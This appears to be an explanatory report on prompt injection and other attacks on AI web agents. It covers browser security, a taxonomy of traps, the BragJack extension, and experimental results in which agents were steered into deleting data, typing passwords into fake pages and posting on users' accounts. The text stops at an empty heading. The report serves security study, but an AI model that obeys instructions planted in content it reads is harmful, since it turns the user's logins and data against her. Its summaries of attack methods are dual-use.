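# Security threats to the reasoning of AI agents acting on the web

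## How web agents work and what browser security was built to protect

A web agent is an AI model that carries out a user's request by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating on them. An agentic browser is a web browser with a web agent built in or installed by the user as an extension. Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that in December 2026 Google opened auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser, to subscribers on its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. The Google vice-president who announced the change had recently used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

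A web agent often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to mail, shopping and bank accounts, and it reads pages that strangers wrote. If one of those pages changes what the model concludes, the agent may use the logins to do harm, even though every program involved works as designed.

Engineers disagree about the remedy. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that runs a browser agent, wants program code rather than the model's judgement to limit what an agent may do. Google combines the two approaches. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes training the model to resist hostile text and restricting the sites it can reach. Knowing what the model receives and what the browser already guards makes the disagreement easier to follow.

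### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a web agent to find her last order and post a question about it on the shop's forum. The shop keeps its order pages at shop.example and its forum at forum.shop.example, and she is logged in to both.

The model takes in text and images and produces text, which an ordinary program turns into clicks and keystrokes. *Computer use*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a loop in which the program sends the task to the model and the model returns one or more actions. The program carries them out in order and sends back a picture of the updated screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Google gives developers much the same loop for its Gemini models, but adds a safety system that can class an action as allowed, blocked, or needing the user's approval.

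The model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text and images it has at that moment. At the start, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the customer's request and a representation of the page on screen, such as a screenshot or the page's source code. A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person would see it, but Vardanyan found that models often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel squares of a pop-up calendar. The source code is more complete but far too long. In Vardanyan's example, a single text box labeled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines.

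Some agents therefore read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. In the tree, the same text box is two short entries, each with a reference number, and the model fills it in by returning a command to type text into element 39. Vardanyan's own agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots. The choice affects security as well as accuracy, because a text rendering may contain words that no human visitor would notice. He cites a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which an agent read text that attackers had hidden from the user in white letters on a white background or in comments in the page's code.

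In the customer's case, the agent first opens her order history. This adds the page to the context, including the product name, the order number and her home address. The model picks out the latest order. The agent then opens a thread about the product on the forum, so the context now also holds posts by a dozen strangers and perhaps an advertisement. Finally, the model writes a question and the program types it into the reply box.

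Her address is still in the context when the model writes that question, because the agent keeps a record of the user's instructions, its own observations and its responses at every step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this record the interaction history in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. Without some such record, the agent would reach the forum with no information about what she bought. Designers can shorten it. Vardanyan describes some systems that keep every page in full and others that compress earlier pages into brief notes. Compression leaves less old material in the context, but a note about an order may still include the address.

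So the customer's request and the strangers' posts reach the model as parts of one input. Developers can mark which part is which. Google does this with spotlighting, a technique that Parker says directs the model to strongly prefer the user's and developer's instructions over anything on the page. The right text might still overcome that preference, and Parker calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read unvetted web content.

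Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The outsider needs only a place to put the text, such as a product review, a forum post or an advertisement, and a way to get the agent to read it. For example, a post on the shop's forum might lead the agent to include the customer's address in her question. Vardanyan interprets the public tests as showing that such attacks still worked after several rounds of fixes.

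### What a browser protects

Browser makers have long assumed that some pages are hostile. The internet standard *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) starts from the observation that a browser handles content from many authors, some of whom may be malicious.

The outermost protection is the sandbox. A browser runs a web page's code in a process with very few rights, so the code cannot open the user's files or start other programs. Chrome adds Site Isolation, which puts pages from different sites into separate processes. These protections don't hinder a web agent, and a prompt injection can succeed without breaking any of them. For example, it could make the agent post the user's home address on a public forum. The sandbox allows this because it is designed to protect the computer, which the post does not harm.

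Pages also need protection from one another, mainly because of logins. When the customer logs in to the shop, the shop's server gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to that site. The server recognises her by the cookie and sends back her orders. Anyone who could send requests from her browser and read the replies would therefore see what she sees, without learning her password. Without a barrier between pages, a malicious page in one tab could read her mail in another. W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a summary from the web's main standards body, describes the barrier's purpose as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

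To decide what belongs together, the browser sorts pages by origin. Wang and colleagues write the origin of a page *w* as

o(*w*) = (scheme(*w*), host(*w*), port(*w*)).

The scheme is the protocol, usually http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the server's full name, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that server, by default 80 for http and 443 for https. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts match. The customer's order page has the origin (https, shop.example, 443), and three other pages compare with it as follows.

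| Page | Scheme | Host | Port | Same origin as the order page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her invoice | https | shop.example | 443 | Yes |
| The order page without encryption | http | shop.example | 80 | No: scheme and port differ |
| The shop's forum | https | forum.shop.example | 443 | No: host differs |

The rule is strict partly because someone who controls a public wireless network can alter an unencrypted page on its way to the user. Barth points out that if the altered page shared an origin with the encrypted one, the attacker could use it to attack the encrypted page. To explain why the host name matters, he gives the example of a university where students publish their own pages on one server and another server holds the grades. The two addresses end the same way, but a student's page should not have access to the grades.

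Barth acknowledges that all the students' pages in this example share a single host and therefore a single origin, so the browser does not isolate one student's page from another's. A forum has the same problem. The seller's official notices and a stranger's first post come from the same origin, so an agent cannot use the origin to tell whose words to believe.

Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may not read data that belongs to another. A script is program code that arrives with a page and runs in the browser. As Wang and colleagues describe the check, the browser labels each running script with the origin of its page, labels each piece of data with the origin of the page it came from, and allows access only if the labels match.

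Barth notes that, unlike reading, sending information to another origin is generally allowed, since a browser that blocked all such requests could not follow a link from one origin to another. Attackers exploit this in request forgery, where a page causes the browser to send a request that the user never intended.

An iframe is a frame in which one page displays another, often an advertisement or a payment form. According to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, a page may usually embed a page from another origin, but its scripts may not read what is inside the frame. A site can also refuse to appear in other sites' frames. The user sees both pages at once, and a model that works from a screenshot of the whole window also receives both, unless the browser removes the frame first. Google's design for Chrome removes frames that are unrelated to the task, according to Parker. Other products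 behave differently, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven of them for this kind of access in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

Browsers also distinguish between content that can act and content that cannot. In Barth's account, an image is passive and carries no authority, whereas a script can reach everything in its origin. Forum operators rely on this distinction when they remove code from visitors' posts and leave only the words. Otherwise a stranger's script could run with the forum's full authority, a flaw called cross-site scripting. But a language model can act on words alone, so a post with all its code removed can still attack an agent that reads it. Wang and colleagues compare an injected instruction to a script that runs on the agent.

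People move data across origins all the time. If the customer copies her order number from the shop and pastes it into the forum, she does not breach the policy. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy is meant to stop automated transfers made without the user's involvement. A person who copies and pastes knows what she is moving and where, and she authorises the transfer by making it.

An agent that does the copying for her fits neither description well. The transfer is automated, since software makes it, but the customer asked for a question about her order, and the agent can hardly write one without naming the product. She authorised it to publish the product's name, but not her address. The same-origin policy cannot distinguish the two because both carry the same label. The browser also makes its check when a script tries to read data, not when a user or an agent types into a box.

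### The main kinds of agent in late 2026

How much harm a misled agent can do depends on what it can read, which actions it can take and whose logins it uses. Products differ on all three, and they change quickly. For example, OpenAI launched the agentic browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, and several of the best-known security tests examined it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

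A page summariser only reads. Gemini in Chrome, for example, can answer questions from up to ten open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*). If a page misleads the summariser, the user gets a bad answer, but the summariser cannot post anything on her behalf. However, summarisers and agents now tend to come in the same product. When Google brought Gemini in Chrome to Android phones across the United States in August 2026, everyone got summaries, and subscribers to the two more expensive plans also got the agent, auto browse (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*).

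Auto browse is the most prominent agent built into a browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the user describes a task, checks a plan and presses a button to start, after which the agent works across her open tabs. It can use her personal data from connected services such as Google Workspace, and may share some of it with the sites it visits. With her permission, Google's password manager signs the agent in without giving the model the password. The agent hands control to the user for steps such as completing a payment. Google also says that it "aims to" ask before it sends a message or submits a form, so the forum customer would probably have a chance to read her question before it was posted.

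McNeal calls auto browse cloud-based, which is true of the model, but the agent clicks in the browser on the user's own device, as 9to5Google (2026) reported at the January launch. The agent can therefore use whatever logins that browser holds.

An extension adds an agent to the user's existing browser. Since October 15, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome has had two modes. In Chat it reads the open tabs, and in Work it can also operate them (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). An extension's permissions can be very broad. OpenAI's guide to its coding agent's extension, *Codex Chrome extension*, lists what Chrome may ask the user to accept, including the power to read and change all her data on all websites. OpenAI's own settings narrow this access, and by default the agent asks before it uses each new site. But OpenAI's software enforces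 these limits, and Chrome still allows the extension all the access the user accepted.

Anthropic's extension leaves more of the choice to the user. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In one, the user approves a plan and its list of sites; in another, Claude reviews each of its own actions for safety; in the third, nothing checks the actions. Anthropic prohibits purchases and account creation in every mode, but does not explain how it enforces this in the third. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who ran their tests in early 2026, advised particular caution with this extension because it could insert its own code into web pages. They rated the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox as less capable and more secure.

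The user can also keep the agent out of her everyday browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that runs on her computer but keeps its own cookies, and a cloud browser that runs remotely and can continue a task in the background. OpenAI recommends the extension only when a task needs her existing logins, open tabs or other extensions. The cloud browser has none of the cookies from her own browser, so a hostile page that misled the agent there could not use her existing login to reach her email. This separation helps less with the forum request, because the agent needs her shop account to find her last order. She would have to sign in to the shop in the cloud browser, and her address and the strangers' posts would then share one context there too.

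## What counts as an attack on an agent's reasoning

An attack on an agent's reasoning changes what the agent concludes or decides, while the software around it runs as designed. Suppose a stranger's post on the shop's forum leads the agent to include the customer's home address in her question. The browser loads the post correctly, and the program types exactly what the model returns. The only error is the model's decision to include the address.

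In an attack on an agent's reasoning, an outsider (someone other than the user and the agent's developer) tries to make the agent do or believe something that the user would not authorise. The outsider's content must reach the model by a route that the designers built for content, such as a page the agent opens. The harm must also be one that the model would have prevented by judging the content correctly.

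Prompt injection is the best-known kind of attack on an agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it partly by the attacker's aim, which is to get the model to do something its user never requested. The aim matters because harmless pages are also full of instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Definitions that count every outside instruction as an injection put this in the same class as a command to email out all the user's data. The paper instead treats an instruction in outside content as necessary but not sufficient for a prompt injection, and considers whether the resulting action serves an authorised objective.

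The sender of a message can matter as much as its wording in determining whether it is an attack. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an email asks the recipient to reply with the details of a company's stock-market launch. The email may be an ordinary request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from anyone else, so a filter that examines only the wording cannot distinguish the two cases.

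### Where the boundaries lie

In August 2025, Brave's security team showed that instructions hidden on Reddit could lead Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to extract an email address and a one-time passcode. The instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The Hacker News pointed out that the attack involved no memory corruption and no code execution. It was not a software exploit, which makes a program do something its programmers meant to rule out, for example by corrupting the computer's memory so that it runs the attacker's code.

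Other attacks are harder to classify. Agents typically refer to a page's buttons and boxes by number, assigned in the order they appear. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that an attacker can predict a number and plant data that exploits it. An agent with a harmless task, such as summarising product reviews, may then click on something the attacker chose. The researchers confirmed the flaw in Claude in Chrome and two other products. This is an attack on reasoning because every program follows its code and the model is wrong about what it is clicking. But much of the fault lies in the numbering, which engineers could change without changing the model.

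In a jailbreak, the user herself writes a prompt to get past the model's safety rules. Because she gives the orders, nobody has misused her authority. *Harness Matters* (2026), which measures the security of web agents, accordingly separates malicious user prompts from attacks that come from websites. But the wording can be the same in both. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) describes jailbreaks in web pages that an agent reads during its normal work. A jailbreak placed there is an attack on the agent's reasoning, and the user is one of its victims.

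An adversarial image is a picture altered with computed changes, usually too small for a person to notice, to make a model misread it. In the classic case, a program puts the picture in the wrong category, and no agent is involved. But the technique can also be used to attack an agent. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to an image encoded an instruction, which the model followed when the user asked an innocent question about the picture. An image can be both adversarial and an attack on reasoning, because the first term refers to how the image was made and the second to its effect on an agent.

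An agent can also publish a home address with no attacker involved, because the model mishandled a form. Franklin and colleagues want regulators to distinguish deliberate traps from content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. The user suffers the same loss either way, and it may not be possible to tell which happened from a record of the agent's clicks. Lecture slides from UT Austin count both attackers and accidents as sources of danger, since an outdated file can lead an agent to run a harmful command just as a malicious email can.

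An agent may also misbehave because its model acquired harmful goals in training, whereas an attack on reasoning changes only what the model reads. Running the agent on harmless pages helps to distinguish the two, since a model with harmful goals may misbehave there too. This test can miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, including one whose training data someone poisoned to make it do so.

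### Six classes of trap

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, gives the most comprehensive classification of these attacks. It defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource, engineered to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. It sorts traps into six classes by the part of the agent, or of the system around it, that they target.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that no human visitor sees |
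| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative wording that tilts the agent's summary of a product |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements planted in documents that the agent later consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text that leads the agent to send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fake financial report that sets off a chain of automated selling |
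| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | Technical summaries that a non-expert is likely to approve |

Content injection exploits the difference between what the agent reads and what a person sees. A server may recognise a visiting agent and send it a different page from the one people get. Semantic manipulation, which needs no overt command, includes attempts to get past a second model that checks the agent's work, for example by presenting phishing as a security exercise. Cognitive state attacks can outlast a visit because the agent stores the planted material and retrieves it in a later session.

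Behavioural control targets an agent's actions directly. Examples include stealing data and getting an agent that can delegate work to create a helper that follows the attacker's instructions and has the agent's own privileges. Systemic traps depend on agents being similar. If thousands of agents run on similar models and read the same false signal, they may all rush to sell the same company's shares, although no single sale would have done much harm.

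The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as "more theoretical" and predicts that such attacks will emerge as the use of agents grows. But in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. His paper supports that claim unevenly. For attacks on the human overseer, it cites an incident report in which hidden text made summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as repair instructions. For traps that send many agents after one limited resource, it cites game theory and experiments with learning agents, but describes the attack itself only as something an adversary could do.

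The classes also overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. Hidden text that leads an agent to post the customer's address is content injection because of how it reaches the agent, and behavioural control because of what the agent then does. It is also an attack on reasoning as this report uses the term, although Franklin and colleagues use "reasoning" only for semantic manipulation. The broader sense better describes how the attack works, because hidden text is harmless until the agent decides to act on it.

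*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) divides attacks more simply, into those on what an agent believes and those on how it navigates. To test the second kind, the experimenters planted fake papers in an academic search tool and linked them by citations, so that an agent following the references could get stuck in a loop. GPT-4o, by then an old model, used about 42 per cent of its tool calls on fake papers. Such an attack can waste the agent's budget without stealing anything or giving the user a false answer.

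### Four hard cases

Text on a shop page that customers cannot see, and that tells agents to recommend a certain kettle, is an attack whether or not a particular agent complies. An instruction in plain view can also be an attack, and hidden text can be legitimate. Web developers routinely write labels that only screen readers pick up, and agents that use the accessibility tree depend on them. Franklin and colleagues propose standards that would let websites mark content as meant for AI, which a shop could use to give agents the kettle's dimensions without showing them to customers. Visibility mostly affects detection, and *The Devil is in the Context* treats it as determining whether a user or a filter is likely to notice an attack.

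A review that is true but slanted is harder to classify. Suppose a customer who loves her kettle writes a glowing review that doesn't mention the noisy lid, and an agent reads it and recommends the kettle. This is not an attack, because the user sent the agent to collect opinions, and every other reviewer influenced its conclusion too. It would be an attack if the manufacturer posed as a customer and chose words for their known effect on language models. Franklin and colleagues mention phrases such as "the industry-standard solution", which sound objective and make a favourable summary more likely. Every sentence in such a review may be true, but the user asked for customers' opinions and received an advertisement written to influence the agent.

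In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI lists biasing a shopping agent's opinion as a simple objective for a prompt injection attack, although it has hidden instructions in mind. When the text contains no instruction, there is very little to detect, because the manufacturer's review and the customer's could be word for word the same. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that current classifiers cannot detect manipulation that depends on context. It argues that prompt injection is becoming a problem of judgement, and proposes that agents assess whether each flow of information is appropriate to its setting. In the kettle example, the agent would have to find out who wrote the review, which it often cannot do from the page.

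A phishing page imitates a bank or a mail service to collect passwords. If an agent enters the user's details there, an outsider has misled the agent while the browser worked as designed, so this is an attack on reasoning, even if the page would have fooled a person too. The page may contain no instructions beyond the ordinary labels on its form, and *Harness Matters* classifies deceptive website design separately from prompt injection. In the University of Washington's account of his and Roesner's browser tests, Kohlbrenner compares the attacks to those used on people, "but tailored for machines", and adds that agents still fall for tricks that people would not. If the agent passes the fake page to the user and she types the password herself, the attack belongs to the human-in-the-loop class instead.

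The fourth case is BragJack, a malicious browser extension that could take over the AI assistants in five products: Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension. Researcher Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed it in September 2026, and The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains how it worked. In each product, the model runs on the vendor's servers, while a component in the browser reads the screen and carries out actions. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome. Extensions are not supposed to be able to command the component, but they can alter web pages. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, one for changing pages and one for changing network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page. That code could then send the assistant instructions as though they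 came from the vendor.

In Chrome, the extension could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but it could not control the agent. This was a software exploit because it did not depend on the model's judgement. In the other four products, the extension could control the agent. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports a demonstration in which an agent summarised the user's emails and passed them to the attacker. Trent contrasts the method, "prompt forcing", with classic prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions.

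A model that obeys such instructions has arguably judged well on the evidence it had, since they arrived through the channel reserved for legitimate instructions. A more suspicious model might have refused to send the emails, but the main failure was in the software that should have kept the extension out. BragJack is therefore best classed as an exploit that delivers a prompt. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. The attack works only if the victim has already installed the extension, and the researchers who demonstrated it had not seen it in real use.

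### The argument for a shift in security

Most of these cases involve no broken software, and this leads some researchers to argue that web agents change what security has to protect. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent acts with the user's authority.
2. Strangers' content helps determine the agent's next step.
3. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, or honest content from misleading content.
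4. Existing protections check code, origins and credentials, but not meaning.

If all four are true, an attacker can gain the use of the user's authority without breaking those protections.

**The user's authority.** Cohen (2025) observes in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* that an agent operates with the user's privileges across sites. OpenAI, writing about hardening its Atlas browser, said an attacker might therefore forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud, among other things.

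But designers decide how much authority an agent gets, and they could give it less. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI advised people to use Atlas's logged-out mode when possible. This is a good objection, but acting on it makes agents less useful. An agent without a login cannot find a customer's last order, and in the University of Washington tests, the least risky of the seven products, Firefox's AI mode, was also the least capable. Web agents need authority for the tasks that make them most useful, though designers can still reduce that authority one permission at a time.

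Much of what a web agent's model reads when choosing its next action comes from people the user has never met. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) runs its tests on copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because they give users many places to write, such as reviews, comments and profiles.

A designer might try to let web pages influence an agent without controlling it, by having the agent fix its whole plan before it opens any page. A forum post could then supply information but never add a step. That would stop many attacks, including a post that tries to send the agent to the customer's mailbox. This design suits a request whose steps are known in advance, but it suits a request to choose the best kettle much less well, because the pages are supposed to affect that decision. A fixed plan also leaves some details to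 be filled in from the pages. *LoginTrap* (2026), which studies phishing-style attacks on web agents, notes that an attacker may alter a single detail of a legitimate action. For example, the agent might make the planned payment but send it to the wrong account.

Markers that separate the user's instructions from outside text are not enough to prevent attacks. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model processes the whole context as text, so carefully written content can weaken or bypass the markers.

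The most serious reply is that people have the same weakness. Employees fall for fraudulent invoices, and companies still let them make payments. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. Models can also improve with training. The Decoder called the comparison misleading, and the two problems differ in at least one important way. An attacker who finds text that deceives one copy of a model can use it on every user's copy, whereas a con artist has to deceive each employee separately.

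The reply also works better for separating instructions from data, a technical problem that a different kind of model might solve, than for telling honest content from misleading content. The latter often requires facts that are not on the page, such as who paid for a review, and no improvement in reading will supply them. An agent could look for them elsewhere, but some of those sources might also be hostile.

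Among existing protections, the same-origin policy compares the origins of scripts and data, and servers check cookies, but neither check depends on what a sentence means. Web security specialist Olejnik warns in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that an agent may treat a site's text and images, as well as its code, as commands. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) concludes that long-standing web security assumptions fail when agents act for users.

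By contrast, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, attributes the attacks the company carried out to inadequate isolation. It likens them to cross-site scripting and request forgery, which engineers spent years building defences against. On this view, those defences are still sound, but browser makers have neglected to extend them to agents and should now do so.

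That is true of many of the attacks, including those in which one site obtains another site's data. But in a mailbox, a hostile message and the user's private letters come from the same origin, so separating sites does not stop an agent that reads the message from deleting the letters. Separation also can't determine what an agent may carry between two sites when the user has asked it to work on both. The premise therefore still holds, but it supports a narrower claim than the claim that web security has become obsolete.

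### Two policies from one conclusion

The conclusion is that an attacker can succeed without breaking existing protections. It does not determine which premise engineers should try to make false, and it is compatible with two policies.

One approach is to protect the agent's reasoning. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a cycle in which OpenAI trained language models to act as attackers and then trained its agents to resist the attacks those models found. Franklin and colleagues call the integrity of what agents believe "the fundamental security challenge of the agentic age". They recommend training similar to OpenAI's, filters that assess a source before the agent reads it, and monitors that suspend an agent when its behaviour changes suspiciously.

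The other policy is to assume that someone will eventually fool the agent, and to limit the resulting damage. OpenAI also takes this view in its post on designing agents, which compares an agent to a customer service employee. A company expects some callers to lie to its staff, so it restricts what each employee can do. The UT Austin slides describe each attack as an untrusted source paired with a "sink", meaning a tool or channel through which the agent can change or disclose something. A rule at the sink need not depend on why the agent is trying to act. If the browser blocks the agent from sending the customer's address to the forum, the address stays private whether a stranger's post misled the model, the model made a mistake or its training gave it bad goals.

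Such a rule does not help against the manufacturer's fake review. The product, shop and price are all permitted, but the user still gets the worse kettle. Only better judgement by the agent or the user could have prevented that. The policies therefore suit different harms. The case for limits is strongest where a wrong action would be serious and a program can recognise that action without understanding the page.

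Both policies assume that the underlying software is sound. Even a perfectly trained model cannot stop a program that reads the user's files without going through the model, as BragJack did in Chrome. CyberScoop reported that the security firm LayerX found a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that let any other extension, even one with no special permissions, plant hidden instructions for Claude. Limits can fail in the same way, because requiring approval doesn't protect the user if the attacker's program can give it. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that extensions could abuse a feature of Anthropic's software to approve prompts and run code on the user's computer.

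## Instructions planted in web pages

Experiments since 2025 show that instructions planted in web pages often divert agents from their tasks. Published rates of how often the attacker then achieves the intended harm range from 0 to 100 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as success and how many tries they allowed.

### How the text reaches the agent

Comments and replies are the easiest places to plant instructions. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer et al., 2026) describes a program that automatically searches for successful attacks on web agents. On all three sites where it planted text, replies worked better than new posts or listings. A new forum post soon moved down a busy feed and the agent never saw it, whereas a reply appeared on the page the agent had come to read. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi et al., 2025) adds other places where instructions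 can be planted, including emails, shared documents and advertisements, which an attacker can aim at one bank's customers.

Besides using white lettering, an attacker who controls a page can hide text from people by positioning it thousands of pixels off the edge of the screen, or by putting it in labels meant for screen readers or metadata meant for search engines. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarises ten live examples found by X-Labs, the research group of the security company Forcepoint. The examples used several of these hiding places.

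Agents that work from screenshots can read text inside an image, but agents that read only the page's code may miss it. Shapira and colleagues consider plain text effective against both kinds of agent. An attacker's server can also send agents a different page from the one people get, as in the traps that Franklin and colleagues describe. An investigator who later opens the same address in an ordinary browser may then find nothing wrong.

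*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's software converts each page before the model receives it, and that this conversion can remove or alter the planted text. An attack may therefore reach one agent but not another that opens the same page.

### How it displaces the user's task

Once the planted text is in the context, both it and the user's request can influence the agent's next action. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined Browser Use, an open-source agent used in many of the experiments. Its standing instructions included no warning about prompt injection and no boundary around text from web pages. The software also put the page, including any text from an attacker, at the end of the model's input, and language models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a long input.

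In many successful attacks, the model's written reasoning suggests that it is still trying to help its user, because the planted text presents the attacker's action as a step that her task requires. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used text of this kind. Some of it falsely claimed that the agent had to delete a software project in order to comment on it, and many agents started to delete the project. Attackers did better when they knew what the user had asked for. Text that mentioned her request diverted an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 50 per cent of tests, compared with 32 per cent for generic wording.

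Shapira and colleagues used a gentler version, which they call task-aligned injection. A comment might look like a notice from the website and recommend another page for a more complete summary. OpenAI had trained its Operator agent to resist such attacks, but Operator was less likely to warn the user when the text was worded as a recommendation than when it was worded as an order.

If an attack takes several pages to carry out, the instruction must also stay in the agent's context. Most agents keep a history, so it stays there automatically. For agents that keep none, Evtimov and colleagues put the instruction in the web address of the next page, so that it would appear in the model's input again when the page loaded. This also hid the attacker's real aim until the agent had followed the link. Against GPT-4o, the method diverted the agent in 62 per cent of tests, compared with 24 per cent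 for plain text.

### Diversion, wrong action and full success

In one of the recorded *WASP* runs, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4o to upvote a forum post. Planted text said that the voting function had moved, which diverted the agent into following a link to the user's account settings. The agent then typed the attacker's email address into the settings form. This would have had no effect on its own, but the agent also saved the change, which completed the attacker's full goal.

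The same agent can look safe or unsafe if researchers report only one of these outcomes. Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured the first and last separately. They ran copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, in a closed environment where the attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as posting a comment. They combined 21 attacker goals with two user requests on each site and two styles of planted text, which gave 84 tests per agent. A program checked the final state of the site for full success, and GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the text had diverted it.

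The agent running on OpenAI's o1 did worst. The planted text diverted it in 86 per cent of tests, but it completed the attacker's goal in only 17 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 without a defensive prompt, the figures were 54 and 4 per cent. The researchers also reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand. In nearly half, the agent's first action after reading the text served the attacker, but it often then clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's request. They called this "security through incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved.

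*MUZZLE* gave that warning some support a year later, although it changed the attacker more than the agent. Its program first runs an agent on a harmless task and records everything the model reads. It then ranks the places where an outsider could write, plants a text in the best one and checks how the agent responds. If the attack fails, the program rewrites or moves the text. The attacker needs to record an agent's traffic only while developing the attack, and can do so on their own copy of the agent. Planting the finished text requires only a normal user account.

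Syros and colleagues tested the program in simulated versions of four web applications, with five runs for each attacker goal. Browser Use with GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18, or 33 per cent. In *WASP*, no agent running on GPT-4o had completed more than 4 per cent. The most successful attack used a fake page, presented as a verification step, to get the user's password. GPT-4o hesitated to reveal the password when told to do so outright, but typed it into the fake page in four of five runs. In another attack, text on a classified advertisements site led the agent to log in to a separate database tool and delete a table. This raises the question of whether browsers still keep websites apart.

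After a diversion, an agent's behavior depended on its model and the software around it. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task when the next step involved a word such as "delete". It deleted the user's forum account in one run of five, while GPT-4.1 did so in four of five. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and an executor, and the planner receives only the success or failure of each step, so it could not detect that the executor had switched to the attacker's goal. Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for Browser Use on the same goals.

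Syros and colleagues compared their method, *MUZZLE*, with the fixed text from *WASP*. *MUZZLE* reached the full goal in 26 of 30 runs and the fixed text in 6. They had chosen goals for which they already had a working attack, which favours *MUZZLE*, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The paper's headline figure of 44 attacks equals the number of successful runs across all the tests, including repeats of the same goal, so it is not a count of different methods. None of the agents had defences designed for prompt injection.

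*Mind the Web* reports the highest success rates. Shapira and colleagues built a travel website, posted hostile comments on it and gave four agents tasks such as summarising the page. One agent joined a video meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, saying this would improve its summary, and published a confession of theft on the user's Twitter account. In a further experiment, they ran Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20 times for each combination of attack and model. Attacks meant to send the agent to another site or stop its work succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, and those meant to steal a file or post on social media succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent.

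These results are compatible with the low completion rates in *WASP*. Several of the attack goals in these tests take only one or two steps, so the agent has few chances to make a mistake. The user's request was also open-ended, so the agent could treat extra steps as part of the task, and the researchers reworded some of the harder attacks for particular models. The figure of 80 to 100 per cent applies to Browser Use. Operator usually asked the user before posting anything, and Shapira and colleagues found that making it submit a comment was much harder unless the user had told it to complete the whole task on its own.

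### Attacks on live websites

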